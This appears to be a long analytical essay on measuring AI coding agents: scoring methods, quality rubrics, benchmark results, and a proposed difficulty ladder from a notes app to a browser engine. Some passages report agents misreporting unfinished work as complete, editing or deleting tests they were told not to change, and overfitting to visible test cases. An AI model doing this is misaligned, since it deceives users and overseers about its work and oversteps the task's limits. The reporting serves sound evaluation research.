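In real programs, many tests depend on the same code. If the function that saves a record is broken, the tests for editing, searching and sorting records will probably fail as well. Suppose the 2,000 tests fall into 20 groups of 100, and the tests in each group always pass or fail together. If each group has a 99.9% chance of passing, the average share of tests passed is still 99.9%, but the agent passes all 2,000 tests 98% of the time instead of 14%. When it fails, it fails at least 100 tests.

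So the simple formula exaggerates how fast full solves should disappear. The rate depends on how many things can go wrong separately, which is usually much smaller than the number of tests. The number of failed tests is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes, since one wrong line may cause 100 failures.

Many failed attempts fail only a few tests. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), agents take over unfinished work, including 165 incomplete attempts at tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of changes to existing software. In 88 of those attempts, only one to three tests were still failing. Under full-solve scoring, those 88 count the same as an attempt that passes no tests. But they aren't necessarily close to finished, because some of the passing tests check behavior that already worked before the attempt, and the few that still fail may cover the one feature requested.

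### What each score hides

A full-solve rate doesn't show how close the failed programs came to passing every test. With a 95% threshold, a passing result doesn't show which tests failed. A program with 2,000 tests can fail 100 of them and still pass, even if those 100 include every test of its password checks.

The average share of tests passed doesn't fall merely because a program has more tests, but very different results can produce the same average. An average of 50% could mean that half the programs pass every test and half pass none, or that every program passes half its tests. A customer would much prefer the first. The average also depends on how many tests the test writers wrote for each feature. If they wrote 50 for a rarely used export option and one for logging in, the export option counts 50 times as much.

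*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for the same runs. Its 100 tasks are changes to existing software, chosen because current models find them difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 67.3% of the available credit, yet on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. For weaker models, full credit was too rare to be informative. Four of them earned it in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. Full-credit scoring would have the same problem on the upper rungs of a ladder, where most models would score close to zero.

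Vrdoljak and colleagues try to keep the detail of partial credit without rewarding a change that misses the point. Each task has a list of criteria, most of which are automatic tests. Criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and a score *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Normally the score is the weighted sum:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

The task's author can mark some criteria as blockers. A change that fails a blocker can't score above a cap, such as 0.60. Some tasks also have gates, which carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the change fails them. Suppose a task involves rearranging a database, and keeping the old records is a blocker with a cap of 0.60. An agent that meets 90% of the criteria by weight but loses some of those records scores 0.60. If it also edited the project's own tests and the task has a gate against that, it scores zero.

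### Working code that nobody would accept

A score based only on tests leaves out whatever the tests don't check. In August 2025, METR examined how much such scores leave out. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR scored the agent's work with the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

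The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none could be merged, or accepted into the project's code, without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read. In one, the main function was also wrong in a way that the tests had missed.

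METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. So the agent's work was still useful, but a score of 38% would have misled a buyer. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects are mature, with hundreds of contributors and much stricter rules than most software projects.

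### Raising the standard instead of the size

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer benchmarks address METR's question with current models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published in June, presents 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spent over 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a solution.

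Lu and colleagues made the tasks harder by raising the quality standards instead of asking for larger changes. Agents find the tasks harder than those in DeepSWE, even though the solutions are shorter. Stricter grading can therefore substantially change an agent's apparent limit, even when the programs are no bigger.

Each task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Some are blockers, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE, but here a solution that fails a single blocker scores zero. A solution that passes them all gets the total weight of the criteria it meets, including optional ones for things like style and readability. FrontierCode checks the criteria in several ways:

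- Ordinary tests check that the change works, and commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the problem.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- If good solutions could reasonably use different names, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the agent's code before they run.
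- A language model reads the code and judges qualities that tests can't measure.

One task shows how strict the grading can be. The agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that the program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output could never catch the difference. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of the message will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so an otherwise perfect solution scores zero. Reasonable developers could disagree about whether it deserves a zero.

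The second version of the benchmark came out on October 27. These are four of the results from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

This may reflect larger tasks as well as higher standards in version 2.0. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in projects that are 25% bigger. The higher standards include 43% more blockers and new "thoroughness" criteria for things an agent should work out for itself, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

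As with full solves, adding blockers lowers scores even if each one is as easy to pass as before. If a solution has an independent 90% chance of passing each blocker, it passes all ten 35% of the time and all 14 only 23% of the time. To separate the effect of size from that of the new criteria, Cognition could regrade the version 2.0 solutions without those criteria. If scores rose most of the way back to their earlier level, size would have mattered little.

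Outsiders can't do this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. The scores on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page come from Cognition's leaderboard. The June announcement is also unclear about a main accuracy claim, describing 81% in one place as the reduction in wrong solutions accepted and in another as the reduction in all grading errors. An independent check would be worth having, because Cognition has a commercial interest in how buyers compare coding agents.

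Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives a cleaner estimate of how much quality standards lower solve rates. It reports two rates for each model on the same 100 tasks, a "basic" one and a "tasteful" one with stricter requirements. Opus 5.5 falls from 61.8% to 39.3%, GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 36.8%, and Fable 5.1 from 57.9% to 34.7%. More than a third of the working solutions fail on quality, which is still much better than METR's result of none of four passing, even allowing for the different tasks and standards.

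### Most of the tests and almost none of the assignments

In larger jobs, the gap between partial and complete success can be large. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of its 101 assignments involves a different real project. An agent starts with a short handover note and must then collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve the contradictions and write the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

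According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German report on the paper, GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Opus 5.5 completed seven. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average.

Failures in these results also cluster strongly. If each test had an independent 63% chance of passing, an agent would complete an assignment with 20 tests about once in 10,000 attempts. Astra completed one assignment in 13. It evidently did very well on some assignments and failed large blocks of tests on others, which neither headline figure shows alone.

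Xuan also gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Each passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but they completed no more assignments than before. The agents built more of what the company wanted but still left something out almost every time. The measured benefit of the better specification therefore depends on whether success means the average share of tests passed or the number of assignments completed.

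Omissions matter more when agents report the missing work as finished. According to KIberblick, 255 of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as finished (31%) failed their tests. In 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, the agent changed or deleted test code. A customer who can't read code has little to judge the program by except the agent's report and whatever they try out themselves.

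A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the colleagues in this company, and human colleagues might answer questions better or worse. That could affect how many requirements an agent collects, but it can't explain why agents completed so little when they had all the requirements from the start.

### Who does the grading

The great advantage of tests over rubrics is that a test gives the same program the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. OpenAI had earlier recommended that benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

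Two competent graders using a rubric may disagree. FrontierCode tries to reduce this disagreement before any model runs. Each rubric's author writes four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric gives them different scores. The author also tries to get a bad solution to pass, and writes a good solution in a different style to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. ExpertCrowd-SWE runs similar checks with prepared patches, including alternative valid solutions for 35 tasks and attempts at cheating for 30. These checks show that a rubric does what its author meant, but not that another maintainer would have written the same one. The FrontierCode announcement doesn't report how often two maintainers reach the same verdict.

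Language models can apply a rubric cheaply, but they are unreliable reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge whether pieces of work were correct. The table shows the model that best told correct work from incorrect work, along with two others.

| Reviewer | Wrong work it accepted | Correct work it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |
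| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |

A reviewer that flipped a coin would score 50% in both columns. GPT-6 Astra did barely better. Opus 5.5 was a little better, but it approved most of the bad work along with the good. If half of 100 pieces of work were wrong, Opus 5.5 would approve about 85 of the 100, and 46% of those 85 would be wrong.

The models also make different kinds of errors. The Claude models in the study accepted at least 77% of the wrong work, while the GPT models accepted 40% to 55% of it but rejected at least 41% of the correct work. If Opus 4.8 graded a difficulty ladder, almost every program on every rung would pass, and the curve would be nearly flat. GPT-6 Astra would fail far more of the same programs, even on the easy rungs.

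FrontierCode's model graders aren't necessarily as bad, because they judge narrower criteria. "Does every warning go through LOG_WARNING?" is much easier to answer than "Is this work correct?" and gives a model less room to be generous. Vrdoljak and colleagues are more cautious. They worry about bias and reliability, so they use model-judged criteria in only ten tasks, and those criteria carry 0.85% of the benchmark's weight.

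Careful rubrics are expensive. 150 tasks at more than 40 hours each take over 6,000 hours of expert work. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that comes to over $300,000 before anyone runs a model. A ladder would also need a different kind of rubric. FrontierCode, Senior SWE-Bench and ExpertCrowd-SWE all grade changes to existing projects, where a maintainer can point to conventions the agent should have followed. A program written from scratch has no such conventions, and someone may have to read 10,000 lines to judge whether its design makes sense.

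### Code that no person will read

Readable code and tidy documentation help people, so if only agents will ever maintain a program, perhaps it just has to work. Rašić uses SWB regularly and has never looked at its code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human code inspection altogether, and its evidence includes the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench only measures whether repairs pass their tests, so it can't show that passing tests is enough. The review results from Cuadron and Gupta are more relevant, and they are discouraging.

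In 2025, METR considered a milder version of the reply, that the usual standards may matter less to AI systems because they remember more and type faster than people. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because the qualities those standards require seem to become more useful as a project grows.

"It just has to work" is a demanding standard. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from companies' private code, including one in which the agent must correct the tax on every invoice. Some businesses set their own rate, others need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside service, and some customers are exempt. If the service rejects an address, the program must report it and still send the invoice. A customer would notice a wrong tax bill without reading any code. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of runs, though the exact figure means little because there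 are only ten tasks.

An agent may also report that its program works when it doesn't. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build other AI agents and can test them on a set of visible cases. The best average for agents built from scratch was only 19.1 on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders repeatedly fitted their work to the visible cases and reported work as complete when their own records showed otherwise.

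The strongest support for the reply comes from research on later changes. In the study by Orlanski and colleagues, structural erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint, and Cuadron and Gupta found that agents build on their own correct code almost as well as on developers' code. Hidden bugs did far more harm than untidiness. On the other side, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* describes how HumanLayer, Horthy's company, tried leaving agents unattended and ended up with code it considered unmaintainable. That is one company's experience, with no comparison to show what human supervision would have changed.

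Tests often ignore speed, and human approval doesn't necessarily make up for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. On the main workload, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code. FrontierCode's rule that an agent's tests must fail on the original code would have caught those 17. Maintainers merged them, which weakens the case for human review as well as for trusting the agents.

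Security is the hardest of the three to establish by testing, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tried. Nearly half of those 30 merged changes altered the software's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. People miss security problems too. During Cognition's audit of tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. A person confirmed it, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. So an agent could still usefully review the security of a program that no person reads. That may be enough for a notebook on one person's computer, but probably not for a browser, which runs strangers' code.

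## A worked design from a CRUD application to a browser

The eight-rung ladder below is an illustration that nobody has built or tested with an agent, and its human times and budgets are estimates. The first rung should take a skilled person one working day, and each later rung should take about three times as long as the one before. The designers would get this spacing by choosing how many features of each program to require, since "a database engine" could mean a month's work or several decades'.

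| Rung | Program | Specification | Main source of hidden tests | Human effort | Budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes application for one person | one page of requirements | scripted clicks in a real browser | 1 day | $50 |
| 2 | The same with user roles and simultaneous edits | two pages, including who may do what | the same, with two browsers open at once | 3 days | $100 |
| 3 | Booking service across time zones | five pages with worked examples | scripted clicks and an adjustable clock | 2 weeks | $200 |
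| 4 | Command-line toolkit | documentation and a reference program | the reference program's output | 5 weeks | $500 |
| 5 | JavaScript interpreter | the language standard | Test262 | 4 months | $1,500 |
| 6 | Database engine | a manual and a reference database | sqllogictest and simulated crashes | 1 year | $5,000 |
| 7 | C compiler | the C standard | GCC's torture tests and real programs | 3 years | $20,000 |
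| 8 | Browser engine | the web standards and a list of required features | Web Platform Tests | 9 years | $20,000 |

The budgets are based on published costs. A small web application has cost $22, gotree $251 and one of MirrorCode's largest programs $2,600, and rungs 1, 4 and 6, respectively, allow about twice those amounts. Anthropic's compiler cost just under $20,000, and SWB would have cost up to $10,000 at normal prices.

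The human times are much less certain. In Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's developers, guessed that a 16,000-line program would take an engineer several weeks and called the guess "extremely speculative". A fourfold error would move a program by more than one rung. The designers would time several people on the first three rungs and use estimates for the others, where timing would cost too much.

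Each rung needs about ten different programs that take similar effort, and the table names only one of them. Rung 4 could also include a small database that handles one table at a time, a compiler for a subset of C, and an HTML parser that applies simple styles. There are fewer candidates at the top, though an office suite or a 3D design program might take as long as a modest browser.

To keep scores comparable across programs of different sizes, the evaluators would group each program's hidden tests by feature and draw 25 groups. An attempt succeeds if it passes all 25. An agent with an independent 99% chance of passing each group would succeed 78% of the time on every rung, so its score wouldn't drop on larger programs merely because they have more tests. Features whose failure would do serious harm, such as password checks, would always be among the 25.

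### Testing the three web applications

The specifications for the first three rungs would fix the wording of every button and form label so that a script could find them and test the application. This is cheaper and more repeatable than testing with an AI agent, which costs $10 to $20 per application. Real customers don't write such specifications, but the coding system still has to design the database, the layout and the code.

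On rung 2, the script opens two browsers, changes the same note in both and checks that neither edit is lost without warning. On rung 3, it sets the server's clock to the night daylight saving time begins and tries to book the skipped hour. It also has two customers request the last free appointment at the same moment. The specification states the rules for both cases, so a failure can't come from an unmentioned requirement.

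Evaluators must also decide in advance how good an application has to be. *WebGameBench* (2026) had coding agents build 111 small games from fixed specifications and tested them in a browser. Of the best system's games, 76.9% were usable, but only 20.2% earned the top label, "excellent". If a benchmark applied the higher standard only to large programs, scores would fall with size for that reason alone.

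### Public tests for the upper rungs

Four public collections could supply most of the tests for rungs 5 to 8.

| Collection | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test262 | over 50,000 files in May 2025 | speed and parts of the standard |
| sqllogictest | 7.2 million queries | speed, crashes and simultaneous users |
| GCC's torture tests | about 700 runnable programs in a version from around 2002 | behaviour on large programs |
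| Web Platform Tests | 56,552 tests with 1.8 million subtests in December 2024 | overall speed and how well real websites work |

TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript, publishes *Test262*, the language's official test suite. Its tests cover most of the rules in the standard, but the committee doesn't consider the coverage complete, so an agent's implementation could pass every test and still have gaps.

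The database tests use SQL, the usual language for querying databases. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* describes how a script fills query templates with random values, runs the queries on an existing database and saves the answers. A new database must give the same answers. DoltHub's *Testing Dolt's SQL Engine* (2019) describes how DoltHub adopted the collection for its own database engine.

One mistake in sorting could break thousands of queries generated from templates, so millions of these queries provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The specification also has to name the reference database, because results can differ between databases. For example, MySQL returns a decimal when it divides two whole numbers, while some other databases return a whole number.

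Sqllogictest checks only query results, so a database that loses all its records in a power cut could still pass every test. SQLite's developers test for this separately. They stop a program in the middle of a write, scramble the data that hadn't safely reached the disk, and reopen the database. Every interrupted change must be either complete or entirely absent. The ladder could test databases the same way.

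GCC's *C Language Testsuites* describes the torture tests as pieces of code that "have historically broken easily". Some only need to compile, while others must also run correctly. GCC's developers repeat them at several optimisation settings. Other compilers can't always use the whole collection, so LLVM, a rival compiler project, keeps lists of tests to skip with its copy, the *GCC C Torture Suite*. The evaluators would need a similar list of tests for features that their specification doesn't require.

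Small fragments also can't show whether a compiler can handle a large program. Once Anthropic's compiler passed 99% of its tests, Carlini had each agent work on compiling a different real program, such as Redis or Lua. The hidden tests for rung 7 should include programs like these.

Engineers from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and other organisations maintain the Web Platform Tests together (Sender, *WPT*, 2024). Ladybird's October results suggest that the collection has since grown to about 2.25 million subtests. Even Safari fails some of them, so the evaluators should use only tests that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all pass. The documentation in Chromium's copy of the tests also lists some that a person has to run or judge by eye, and an automatic benchmark would have to leave these out.

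The number of browser tests for a feature is a poor measure of its importance. When engineers planned a public results page in 2017, some feared that companies would contribute only tests their own browsers passed, which would produce many shallow tests. Dividing the tests into 25 groups by feature reduces this problem, provided the groups are based on the required features rather than the number of test files.

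Licences affect whether the evaluators can publish altered tests. web-platform-tests uses the 3-Clause BSD licence, which permits modified copies if they keep the copyright notice, and Test262 also has a BSD licence. The script that runs GCC's torture tests is under the GNU General Public License, so anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same terms. SQLite's most thorough tests, TH3, are proprietary. Its original test scripts, with 51,445 cases, are in the public domain but rely on SQLite's own programming interface.

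### Tests that models have probably seen

All four collections have been public for years, so models have probably seen much of them in training. New versions of the tests would make memorized answers less useful.

- For the database, the evaluators change the random values in the templates and ask the reference database for new answers.
- For the compiler, they write new C programs, compile each one with both GCC and the agent's compiler, and compare what the two versions print.
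- For the browser, they change the text, sizes and colours in existing tests and check the results against the three major browsers.
- For JavaScript, they use tests added after the model's training data ends. TC39 had 29,272 files in October 2017, so the collection grew by about 230 files a month up to May 2025.

The new JavaScript tests overrepresent new language features, because TC39 requires tests for each one. Several hundred of them could still show whether an interpreter does well only on old tests.

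Each rung needs one or two unpublished programs, such as an interpreter for an invented language, because fresh tests don't help if a model remembers how SQLite or Chromium works internally.

### Separating size from subject

A compiler is both larger than a booking service and a different kind of program, so an agent that can build the booking service but not the compiler may be failing because of the compiler's size or because it can't build compilers of any size. To tell which, the evaluators can ask for the same program at several sizes, each containing all the features of the previous one.

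The smallest version of the browser only reads HTML into a tree. The second also applies styles, the third calculates the layout and draws the page, and the fourth runs JavaScript. A new agent builds each version from an empty folder, and its budget grows with the required work. The evaluators then run the HTML tests on all four versions, the styling tests on the last three, and so on.

These imaginary results show the percentage of tests passed.

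| Version built | HTML | Styling | Layout | Scripting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML only | 98 | | | |
| With styling | 97 | 94 | | |
| With layout | 96 | 92 | 81 | |
| With scripting | 87 | 84 | 70 | 62 |

Each column uses the same tests, so a fall from top to bottom shows the effect of building a larger program. Here the agent wrote a good HTML parser as a standalone program but a worse one as part of a complete browser. The last figure in each row is for the newest part. If only those figures fell, it would mean that the later parts were harder, not that the program's size had hurt the agent's work. An average over the whole browser would mix the effects of size and difficulty.

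The Web Platform Tests are already sorted into folders by feature, including selectors (the part of a style rule that picks out elements), web addresses and vector graphics, as web-platform-tests' *The Web Platform Tests Project* shows. But many are JavaScript programs, which the first three versions can't run. For styling and layout, the evaluators could use tests in which two differently written pages must look the same. For HTML, they could compare the agent's tree with Chromium's.

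Test262 can be split too. *Just call me Johnny 262 seed* describes labeling tests with the stage at which an invalid program must produce an error. With these labels, a developer can check whether a parser accepts and rejects the right programs without needing an interpreter. JSHint, a tool that looks for mistakes in JavaScript, failed 1,406 tests, just under 6%, when its maintainer tested it this way.

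A database could grow from single-table queries to joins (queries that combine tables) and then to transactions. The first two rungs already form a nested pair, and the booking service could become another if it started with a single time zone. Four or five such families would put several kinds of program on most rungs and spread most kinds across several rungs.

### Extending every program

Every task has a second stage in which the agent extends its program, because many programs work at first and become difficult later. Krishnan suggested a similar extension for Vibe Code Bench, in which agents would add requirements to applications that already worked. On this ladder, the designers write the extension together with the original specification, but the agent sees it only after submitting the first version.

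| Program | Extension |
|---|---|
| Notes application | keep every note's history and let the user undo any change |
| Shared notes | let people edit offline and merge their changes later |
| Booking service | add repeating appointments |
| Command-line toolkit | support a second file format in every command |
| JavaScript interpreter | pause a program and inspect its variables |
| Database engine | answer queries about the data as it was last week |
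| C compiler | support another family of processors |
| Browser engine | lay out text that runs from right to left |

Each extension affects many parts of the program. The agent starts a new conversation with only its code, the original specification and the new request. Afterwards, the evaluators rerun the old tests.

On the first five rungs, another run of the same agent makes the same change to a reference program, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment. This comparison is harder on the upper rungs because the obvious reference programs are too large. SQLite, for example, has about 155,800 lines of code, and an agent could find it harder to locate the right place to change there than to work with a smaller, messier database. The evaluators would have to commission smaller reference programs or skip the comparison.

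Evaluators should also report extension results separately for first versions that passed every hidden test and those that didn't, because unnoticed mistakes caused most of the damage in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

### How many programs each rung needs

Ten programs give only a rough solve rate. If an agent's true rate is 50%, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.16

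or 16 percentage points. The agent could easily solve three or seven of the ten instead of five.

Suppose the true solve rates on two rungs are 70% and 50%. The number of independent tasks needed on each rung to detect that difference is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.7, *p*₂ is 0.5 and their average *p̄* is 0.6, which gives *n* = 93. Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Eight rungs would need 744 programs, more than anyone is likely to prepare and check.

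Running the same programs repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. With *m* tasks and *r* runs of each, the standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*r*)]

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the tasks themselves. If ρ is 0, every run is like a new coin toss. If it is 1, each task either always passes or always fails, and repeating it adds nothing. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours suggest a value of about two-thirds, because about two-thirds of them either always passed or always failed.

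| Attempts | Standard error at a 50% solve rate |
|---|---|
| 10 programs, once each | 16 points |
| 10 programs, three times each | 14 points |
| 10 programs, 100 times each | 13 points |
| 30 programs, once each | 9 points |

Thirty runs spread over ten programs are therefore much less informative than one run each of 30 programs. Treating the runs of those ten programs as independent would give an error of 9 points instead of 14. The mistake can be larger in practice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing AI tests, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the correct standard error is more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

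### One curve for all eight rungs

Fitting METR's logistic curve to all eight rungs needs far fewer programs than comparing two rungs, which ignores the results on the other six.

With the slope from the earlier METR example, tripling the human time divides the odds of success by about three. If an agent's 50% point lies halfway between rungs 4 and 5, the curve predicts a 63% solve rate on rung 4 and 37% on rung 5. Ten programs on each rung would locate the 50% point to within about 0.6 rungs with 95% confidence, which is roughly a factor of two in human time.

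The curve also improves the estimate for rung 4. Its standard error would be about 8 points, compared with 15 from that rung's ten programs alone. Without the curve, rung 4 would need about 34 programs to reach the same precision, and the whole ladder has 80.

This saving depends on the rungs being in the right order and spaced about evenly in difficulty, success falling smoothly from one rung to the next, and the agent being about equally good at every kind of program. The curve also depends on an agent's results on different tasks being independent, but two versions of one browser share many requirements, so an agent that fails the smaller version will probably fail the larger one too. No rung should therefore contain two versions of the same program, and the calculation should allow for related programs on different rungs.

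Eighty programs also wouldn't be enough to measure precisely how steeply the solve rate falls. In this example, the true rate falls from 90% to 10% over four rungs, but the 95% interval for that distance would run from just under three rungs to nearly seven.

### What it would cost

The budgets for the eight rungs add up to $47,350. If one agent attempted ten programs on each rung once, the runs could cost up to $473,500, including the extensions of its own code. Three attempts at each program could cost up to $1.42 million. The top two rungs account for 84% of both totals. If a quarter of each budget is for the extension, repeating the extensions on the reference programs for rungs 1 to 5 would add less than $6,000.

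For an agent with a limit between rungs 4 and 5, most of the money spent on the top rungs would be wasted, because the evaluators expect it to fail there and another failure would reveal little. Using three programs instead of ten on each of the top two rungs cuts the maximum cost from $473,500 to $193,500 and increases the uncertainty about the 50% point by only about 4%.

The evaluators could start with one program per rung, which costs at most $47,350, and then run most of the others near the point where the agent begins to fail. They would still need a few attempts well above and below that point, in case the agent's results don't follow the curve. For a stronger agent, they would need to run all ten programs on the expensive rungs.

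Preparing the ladder would also cost $160,000 if each of the 80 programs took 40 hours of expert work at $50 an hour. FrontierCode's maintainers needed that long for changes to existing projects, so whole programs would probably need more. Having three people attempt every program on the first three rungs would add $156,000.

Preparation, timing and tests of five agents would therefore cost about $1.3 million with only three programs on each of the top two rungs, or $2.7 million with all ten. The total would be lower if some agents finished early. A limit in dollars also gives cheap models more computing than expensive ones. That suits a buyer, but researchers comparing the models themselves should record token counts as well. Carlini's agents, for example, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million for $20,000.

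### Gradual, sudden or no decline

These are imaginary results for three agents, each with ten programs per rung.

| Programs solved on rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sudden decline | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No decline | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The first agent becomes less reliable over several rungs. A customer could use it for programs on rung 4 but should expect to throw away about four in ten of them. No drop between neighbouring rungs is large enough to distinguish from chance, so naming an exact rung where its quality drops would be a mistake.

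The second agent clearly gets worse between rungs 5 and 6. If the two rungs were equally hard, a gap as large as nine against one would occur by luck about once in a thousand times, while a gap as large as seven against five would occur about two-thirds of the time. So ten programs per rung are enough to detect a very steep fall, but not to distinguish 70% from 50%.

The evaluators should check the nested families before calling this a limit on program size. Size or effort is a likely explanation if the compiler family also fails at the effort level of rung 6, but if only the databases fail, the agent's problem is specific to databases. A larger budget and a second harness would help rule out the budget and the harness as causes.

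The third agent fails about a quarter of the time on every rung. Its failures might come from something unrelated to program size, such as submitting programs that don't start. An agent that solved all ten programs on every rung would also show no decline, but the ladder would be too short to reveal its limit.

The extensions can show a decline that isn't visible in the results for the first versions. If an agent solved nine of ten programs on both rung 2 and rung 5, but could extend eight of the rung 2 programs and only two of the rung 5 programs, larger programs would be harder for it to maintain. Having the agent make the same extensions to the reference programs would show whether the difficulty came from its own code.

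### Adding rungs without losing old scores

The lowest rung will eventually become too easy. On SvelteBench, which tests models on small pieces of web pages, 31 entries had perfect scores in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%, while the much older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. Differences among the leaders on such a test are very weak evidence of how well they can build larger programs.

The evaluators could stop running a rung in full once several agents solve at least 95% of its programs. They would still run three of the ten programs as a check, because a new model or harness might fail on a simple program. The published curve should still show the old rung, marked as a partial test.

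New rungs go above the browser. MirrorCode's basic task can scale up, and Adamczewski suggests using programs as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. But AI had solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark's release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recommends releasing a few difficult tasks first to see how models do. This ladder's designers could test models on two programs from a proposed ninth rung before preparing the rung's other eight programs.

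To connect old and new scores, several agents must attempt both sets of programs. Subtracting a fixed number wouldn't work, because the gaps between models can change. Cognition published models' scores on both versions when it moved from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0, and Grok 4.7 was 2.4 points behind SWE-2 on the old version but 4.7 points ahead on the new one.

A better method is to keep the old programs' estimated difficulties fixed and use the shared agents to place the new programs on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* similarly combines different benchmarks on one scale. The shared agents should include some that solve only a few of the new programs and some that solve most of them.

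Replacing a leaked program works the same way, though the evaluators shouldn't replace too many at once. Keeping seven of a rung's ten programs unchanged would link its old and new versions reasonably well. If the budget or harness changes at the same time, a few agents must also attempt the unchanged programs under both sets of conditions.

AI companies eventually withdraw old models, so the evaluators should keep every program that agents submit. If someone finds a faulty test in 2028, the evaluators can correct it and regrade the programs from 2026 without rerunning the original models.
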